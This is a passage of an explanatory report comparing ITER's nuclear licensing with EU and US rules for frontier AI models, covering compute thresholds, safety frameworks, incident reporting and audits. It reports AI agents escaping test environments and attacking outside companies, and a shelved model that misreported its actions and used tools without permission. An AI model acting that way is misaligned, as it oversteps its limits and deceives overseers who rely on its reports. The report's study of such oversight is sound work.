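| First plasma, or start of research | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full plasma current | 2033 | 2036 |
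| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |
| Fusion gain (Q) of at least 10 | | 2044 |

The nine-year slip in the first row overstates the delay. The 2025 plasma would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, while the 2034 start is for a much more complete one. Deuterium-tritium operation has slipped by four years.

The pandemic and uncertainty from the war in Ukraine added to the trouble with components, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*, Barabaschi said in 2023 that ITER would have missed the old dates even without such setbacks, and talked of ending a culture of hiding problems. Having just taken over as director, he had some reason to blame the old plan, but he was also admitting that his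 own organization was at fault.

Licensing was among the difficulties that led ITER to replan, though nobody has published an estimate of the delay it caused. The refusal has stood for almost five years but has not stopped the work that precedes the refused step. ITER installed its sixth module almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the seventh on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by mid-2027.

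The hold point could begin to delay the project in 2027, when ITER intends to start preparing its welding equipment. It now plans to weld all nine sectors at once, which would take about 30 months, but first needs ASNR to approve two files. It has submitted the one on radiation protection and the tokamak's supports, and planned to submit the other, on the vessel, in 2026. If ITER submits that file at the end of 2026 and ASNR again takes a year, the answer would come at the end of 2027. Another refusal would leave all nine sectors unwelded in the pit.

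### What ITER and its regulator changed

ITER found that it could not write a convincing safety case for the machine's whole life in advance, because nobody knows how much dust the machine will make, how much tritium its walls will retain or how reliable its parts will be. It has therefore proposed to justify each phase of operation with what it learned in the previous one, and to update the safety report at each hold point. ASNR still has to approve the details. The approach is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that can be corrected.

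The project also replaced the beryllium planned for the vessel's inner wall with tungsten. Beryllium is toxic, wears away quickly and traps tritium, so the change should make licensing easier. But a plasma tolerates roughly a thousand times less tungsten than beryllium, and ITER has had to add heating power and a wall-coating system to compensate. ASNR inspected the site five times in 2025 and concluded that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes.

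The regulator has changed its approach too. IRSN's staff had mostly worked on fission, and in the early meetings they tended to think of ITER's vacuum vessel as similar to a water-cooled reactor's pressure vessel. French law classed the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, although the largest forces on it are electromagnetic and the pressure of its cooling water is minor. ITER asked for an exemption in March 2025, and ASNR granted it on 14 April 2026 in *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026).

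The exemption came with replacement duties. ITER has a year to list the requirements the vessel must meet, based on recognized engineering codes. It must also define what size of weld defect is acceptable, and an accredited third party must check the vessel's manufacture and installation. ITER's governing council welcomed the change in June, saying it would save time and money. Barabaschi had made the issue a priority soon after he took office in 2022, so the project worked for years under a category that did not fit its machine.

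### What a lighter regime might have missed

Some of the problems ASN objected to would probably have come to light anyway. Any operator would notice sectors that did not fit together, because a leaking vessel cannot hold a plasma. But to find the conflict between the shielding and the slab, someone had to check the whole plant partway through construction, and ITER's own managers had considered the project ready for assembly. British regulators have no compulsory hold points for fusion. American applicants have to describe their shielding, but no provision written for fusion would make them recalculate the load on their foundations when the shielding changes. A regulator who first looked closely at a finished plant might find that it needed thicker walls than its foundations could support.

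The prospect of having to convince a nuclear regulator also influenced the design. If a cooling pipe burst outside the vessel while the plasma was burning, parts of the wall could overheat and fail within seconds, letting steam into the vessel. Under the Japanese criteria at the time, ITER would not have needed a special shutdown system, because gas escaping from the hot wall would put out the plasma. ITER's safety staff thought this might well be true but that they could never prove it reliable enough for a regulator, so they specified a system to stop the plasma quickly. The NRC's near-term characteristics include the correct assumption that fusion reactions stop by themselves in an accident, but ITER's engineers worried that they might not stop before the wall failed.

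The burden of licensing is harder to measure. Ten years passed between the first safety outline and the decree, although ITER had no site for part of that time. Governments funded ITER through those years, but a company that depended on investors might not have survived the wait. ITER is also the first machine of its kind and would hold up to eight times as much tritium as American developers expect to have in their plants, so even a regulator committed to proportionate rules might examine it more closely than a small pilot plant. But Britain expected fusion power plants to hold about as much tritium as ITER and still exempted them from site licensing, the opposite of France's choice.

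Other countries have mostly moved away from reactor rules. On 1 October 2025 the German cabinet adopted an action plan to regulate fusion under radiation protection law instead of the Atomic Energy Act, a change that will require legislation. In Japan, a Cabinet Office expert group advised in March 2025 that fusion machines should for now be regulated under the radioisotope law, which also covers accelerators, rather than the reactor law. But Canada's Class I Nuclear Facilities Regulations, in force since 2000, put fusion reactors in the same class as fission reactors.

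## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

European Union law puts an AI model in its strictest class once a developer has used enough computing power to train it, much as French law treats a site as nuclear once it holds enough tritium. The rules are in the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. They cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.

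The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during negotiations, and lawmakers then wrote a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, by which time developers had replaced most of the models the lawmakers had known. The chapter therefore applies mainly to models built after it was written.

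### How a model comes to carry "systemic risk"

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the examples of a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and an autonomous model that people cannot control. In law, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can check that for a model still in training, so the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic.

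A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks developers to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve chips well in advance and so can work out the total. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it has been trained.

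A developer whose model crosses the threshold may argue that it is not among the most advanced, using actual or predicted test results. The developer has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It may not argue that its safeguards remove the danger, because the duties exist to make it maintain those safeguards. British officials reasoned similarly when they estimated the hazard of a fusion plant by assuming that every barrier had failed.

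The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The Commission considers factors including the model's measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools. After six months, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The European Commission may change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that it issues itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also add other tests of capability. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but it has no deadline or measurable trigger for doing so, and it does not appear to have changed the number by late 2026. The Act as adopted does schedule a general review by August 2029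 and every four years after that, whereas British ministers dropped the fixed review they had proposed for fusion.

### What the developer then has to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document how it trained and tested the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission generally applies these duties to models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

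Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks the models could pose across the EU. These risks include loss of control, attacks on computer systems, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models from theft.

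Most companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted with about a thousand participants. Its signatories promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They make that judgment themselves and don't need an official to agree before they proceed. This differs greatly from nuclear licensing, under which ITER had to stop and wait for its regulator before welding the vessel. An AI developer that has notified the Commission can train and release its model without permission. The Commission can step in later, and it encourages developers to talk during training to its AI Office, the department that enforces these rules.

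### Estimating a model's training compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can estimate training compute from its hardware with the formula C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average.

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 30 days. The Commission's own examples use 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and assume 50 percent utilization. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so

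C = 20,000 × 2,592,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵.

This model is well over the threshold, and would have crossed it on the twelfth day of training. With 8,000 chips, the total falls to 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is barely over. If those chips reached 40 percent of their peak speed instead of 50, the total would be 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is under. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent either way, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether the second model crosses the threshold.

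Another method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For large language models of a common design, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when the training process calculates how to correct the model.

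The methods can give different totals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published figures for its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on a variant of the H100. At 50 percent utilization, this gives 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about one and a half times the first total. The totals would match if the chips had run at about a third of their peak speed, which is plausible, but an outsider can't measure that. Both totals are well under the threshold, so the difference did not matter for V3. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for a collection on the AI Act, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs and of verifying what a developer reports.

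Under the guidelines, a developer's total should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any larger model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A company could therefore use far more than 10²⁵ operations to train a large model it keeps to itself, then release a small model distilled from it that falls below the threshold.

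### Why lawmakers chose compute, and where it misleads

Compute's main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training. It also combines model size and the amount of data into one number, and increases in both have tended to make models more capable. The threshold rarely affects small companies, since the Commission estimated that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros. Capability tests would be more direct, but they need a finished model and go out of date quickly.

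The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that the metric departs from the European tradition of laws that do not depend on a particular technology. That is a reasonable complaint about a law meant to last. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow.

Only two or three models had probably passed 10²⁵ operations when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no official count appears to be available for late 2026. The number at that point is certainly above 30.

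This growth is awkward for a class meant to contain the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is closer to the Act's definition. However, developers could not know years ahead whether they would be covered.

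Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let strong models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, a developer in December 2026 could use a little over 4 × 10²³ operations to match a model that took 10²⁵ in December 2023. DeepSeek gave an early example in January 2025, when it built a reasoning model, R1, on top of V3. R1 took about a third of the threshold's compute and performed about as well on several mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, then among the best models available.

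The Commission can designate a strong model as posing systemic risk even if it took little compute to train. The rules are weaker in covering only models near the current frontier, which the Commission has confirmed is not a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after its competitors have overtaken it. The Commission's partial answer is that society may adapt to more advanced models, for example by improving its defenses, but it has no reason to expect this adaptation to keep pace with AI.

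Developers also now use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Under the guidelines, the compute used for this training, including the attempts, counts toward the total, but the compute used by separate models that grade the attempts does not. Reinforcement learning can raise capability more per operation than further training on text, so a more capable model can have a lower total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by focusing more on reinforcement learning.

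A model can also improve by using more computation when it answers a question, but the Act's threshold counts only the computation a developer uses before release. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent. The same model, without retraining, scored 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computation on each question. A regulator who looked only at training compute would have missed that the model's ability depended on how much a user was willing to pay.

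Training compute is a fair way to decide which companies should report to the Commission, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Several American state laws also use compute to define the most advanced models, but their threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The chapter on general-purpose models applied without penalties for its first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Procedural rules followed on 10 August and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover access to models, the choice of independent experts and a company's right to respond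 before a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Some of these duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 and the rest on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). So the EU began to enforce its rules on the newest and least understood models before its rules on uses it had been planning to regulate since 2021.

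The AI Office has few people for this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They depend heavily on what developers tell them.

The first serious test of the EU's new enforcement powers came almost at once. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the first incident came only days before the powers took effect.

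The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control over AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the first requests for information had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Both OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

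Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

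The Commission may lack the authority to pursue either case. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during testing. The dispute will decide whether European law applies to an AI system while its developer is building it or only once customers can use it.

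Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act would not apply during testing, but would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both remarks. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

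The comparison is intuitive but does not fit the Act's text well. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and nobody supplied these agents to the companies they hacked. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did operate on other companies' computers. But the Act's definition of such testing concerns deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and these incidents were accidents.

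The Commission has a stronger argument, also raised by Bloomberg's sources, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may come from "the development" of those models, as well as from their release and use. The duty to notify the Commission can begin before training does. Neither provision would make much sense if the exemption covered everything before release. The guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run onward and require risk assessment throughout.

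But these duties apply to developers who place a model on the European market. If a company releases a model after an accident in testing, the Commission can argue that the duty to assess its risks covered the test. If the company abandons the model, that argument is much weaker, even though the accident was the same. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

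The point at which the Act starts to apply matters most for models that companies use only internally. Some already help to design and train their successors, and a developer might keep its strongest model for that purpose indefinitely. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers much of this internal use. Supplying an AI system for a developer's "own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service, and a general-purpose model built into such a system counts as being on the market. The Article 2(8) exemption for research and development would then end when the company's own staff began to work with the model, long before any public release. The Commission's published answers support part of this argument, since they allow an exception for models used purely internally but not for those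 with systemic risk.

A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Read broadly, it could cover a model that does only AI research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law, which is lenient toward scientific research on less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions and stricter when a company is developing a product. On this reading, a small model trained to study how deception arises would be exempt, while a model that helps build the company's next product would not. He concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since particle physics is both scientific and enormous, and that research begun for its own sake often ends up in a product. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) finds that the exemptions fail to account for many ordinary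 research practices, and describes this as a burden on researchers.

Pistillo's main argument also depends on where the model is used. A company could run a model only in California, for American staff, and never sell it in Europe. He suggests that the Act might still apply if people in the EU used the model's output, but this is untested. If he is wrong, the Commission would have no clear authority over such a model, however capable it was, even after it damaged a European company.

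## American state laws that make AI developers write their own limits

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to a developer from the moment it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it ever sells access. California has clear authority over a model that a company uses only inside its own offices there. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require the largest developers to decide for themselves the point at which a model becomes dangerous, publish that threshold and act on it, but none caps what a model may be able to do.

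California took this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted evidence-based rules that would "keep pace with the technology itself". He then convened experts to advise on them. By that time the leading companies already had safety frameworks, written statements of which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organization GovAI. Legislators made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The American states therefore built on documents that the regulated companies had written, whereas British ministers had left fusion with regulators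 who already knew it.

### Who has to comply

The three laws share most of their definitions. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, treats a general-purpose model as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. State officials, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate a strong model that falls below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

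Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Investors' money does not count as revenue, so a start-up could raise billions, train one of the strongest models in the world and owe only the lighter duties, which are a short public report on each release, prompt reports of serious incidents, and honesty about the risks.

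A risk is "catastrophic" under all three laws if it is foreseeable and the model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
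- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm that builds up through many small incidents, such as a million minor frauds. The word "foreseeable" limits it further, because AI systems' abilities often surprise the people who build them, and a developer can say that nobody had foreseen a new danger.

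### What developers have to publish and report

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

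Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. This second requirement goes further than European law, because it is still disputed whether that law covers purely internal models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more detail in a framework than California's law does. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's wording but also requires an audit.

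| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
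| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| First official report on updating the law | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow, and it matters more than the deadlines. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Deception counts if a model uses it against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The only other category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

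On a plain reading of the AI laws, OpenAI would probably not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face unless the agents had deceived the company in that way. Nobody was injured, and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. American fusion operators must report missing tritium even if it has harmed nobody. Reports of near misses help a regulator learn about a hazard before it causes a disaster, but the AI laws don't require most near misses to be reported.

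Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay at most 0.2 percent of that revenue for a first violation, far less than the maximum European fine. New York's legislature had set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she signed in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final version also lacks the outside audits included in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

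New York and Illinois have one provision that resembles a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes no information about the model. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### Who has to keep the definitions up to date

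California has the most specific review duty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must assess new evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law directs the department to prefer simple definitions that a company can apply before it begins training and that outsiders can verify. These are good criteria, though a compute threshold is easier for companies to apply before training than for outsiders to verify. The department does not have to reconsider what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

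A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run New York's law. Every year from 2028, it must publish any "recommended updates" to the act. It can also write regulations and add reporting requirements on its own authority, though it presumably could not change the 10²⁶ threshold, which is in the statute. Illinois's emergency management agency will make similar recommendations from 2029. An earlier Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) as introduced that February, would have given a state department the specific job of reviewing the definitions, as in California.

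The AI laws require regular reviews. British ministers dropped such reviews for fusion, and the NRC's commissioners never ordered them. But no legislature has to act on the reviews' recommendations. In California, changing the compute threshold requires a new bill.

### One capability, from test to safeguard

A safety framework is a conditional rule. If tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates it to December 2023 and lists hacking and biological and chemical threats among the areas it covers. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. At "Critical" it also needs them during development, because a model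 that powerful could do damage if someone stole it or it escaped from a test.

For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with the right tools but without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the views of experts.

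After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, the first it had placed at that level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, closer monitoring and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, among the safeguards. Isolation limits which other computers the model can reach, and encryption makes a stolen copy useless without the key. OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and described the protections in its *Safety overview* (2026).

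The rule did part of what its supporters hope for. OpenAI had defined the danger before any of its models presented it, acted when it could not rule the danger out, and told the public within a day. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI itself designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided that the new protections were enough. The threshold also leaves room for judgment, because outsiders cannot check what counts as "many" or "well-protected" systems the way they can check a fusion company's 1 rem calculation.

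Since January 2026 California can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the words in these documents now have legal force.

### Two models that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

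The public record does not show that a written threshold drove this decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had for years set formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but it listed hacking only as an ability to investigate. Anthropic seems to have judged from what the model could do that a general release was unwise. This is some evidence for relying on judgment over rules, because the company responded to a danger for which it had written no threshold. But it could also end the restriction when it chose. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

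In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and decided to work on safer future models instead. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

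*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives the company's explanation in its headline, but here too the threshold is unpublished. Jain compared the shelved model with the previous one. The tests that the shelved model failed measured honesty and obedience, whereas the levels in the Preparedness Framework measure dangerous abilities.

Within one month, OpenAI released the model that had crossed its highest published threshold and shelved one that had failed an unpublished standard. The two decisions are consistent, because safeguards work better on a model that is skilled at hacking but follows instructions than on one that hides what it does. But customers would also have disliked an assistant that misreports its actions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It would have less commercial reason to shelve a model with a dangerous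 ability that customers want to pay for.

The state laws had little effect on what the public learned. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a model to others, and OpenAI never released this one. Any summary of the risks from using it internally would have gone to the state in confidence.

### Limits that developers can rewrite

Critics object that a company can move a threshold when a model is about to cross it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models with dangerous abilities so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the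 framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the rewrite eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. A rewrite prompted by a new danger could as easily make the rules stricter, however.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. The first version of its policy had tied each level of capability to the safeguards Anthropic would need. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with some external review. It also has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Much of what Anthropic had promised to do alone became something it thinks every developer should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

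Anthropic said it had learned a great deal from two years of using the policy, including about the policy's shortcomings. GovAI's researchers were cautiously favorable. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it would not follow, but they expected the overall effect to depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

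It is reasonable for developers to revise their frameworks, since one written in 2023 could not have anticipated the models of 2026. The problem is that the company that benefits from a looser rule also decides whether to loosen it. An American AI developer only has to publish its reasons within 30 days, whereas ITER had to persuade its regulator and accept replacement duties when it wanted an exemption from the French rules on pressure equipment.

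The laws may even encourage vaguer frameworks. All three penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, but none sets a minimum standard for what the framework must promise. An attorney general can more easily prove in court that a company broke a commitment to a measurable threshold than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The laws do prohibit a developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

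### Auditors, resident evaluators and the White House accord

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks on AI developers. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that the state's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

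From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying them and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

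Annual audits should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework. But the auditor only has to check compliance, not judge whether the company set its thresholds in the right place, so a developer with weak limits could pass every year. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their accounts, and the law relies on "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field where few exist.

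Some evaluators now work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

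People with this kind of access can examine a model before release and ask the staff who trained it about problems that an annual audit of documents would probably miss. METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish what it finds, and it has access because Anthropic invited it.

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. At the launch, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House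 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

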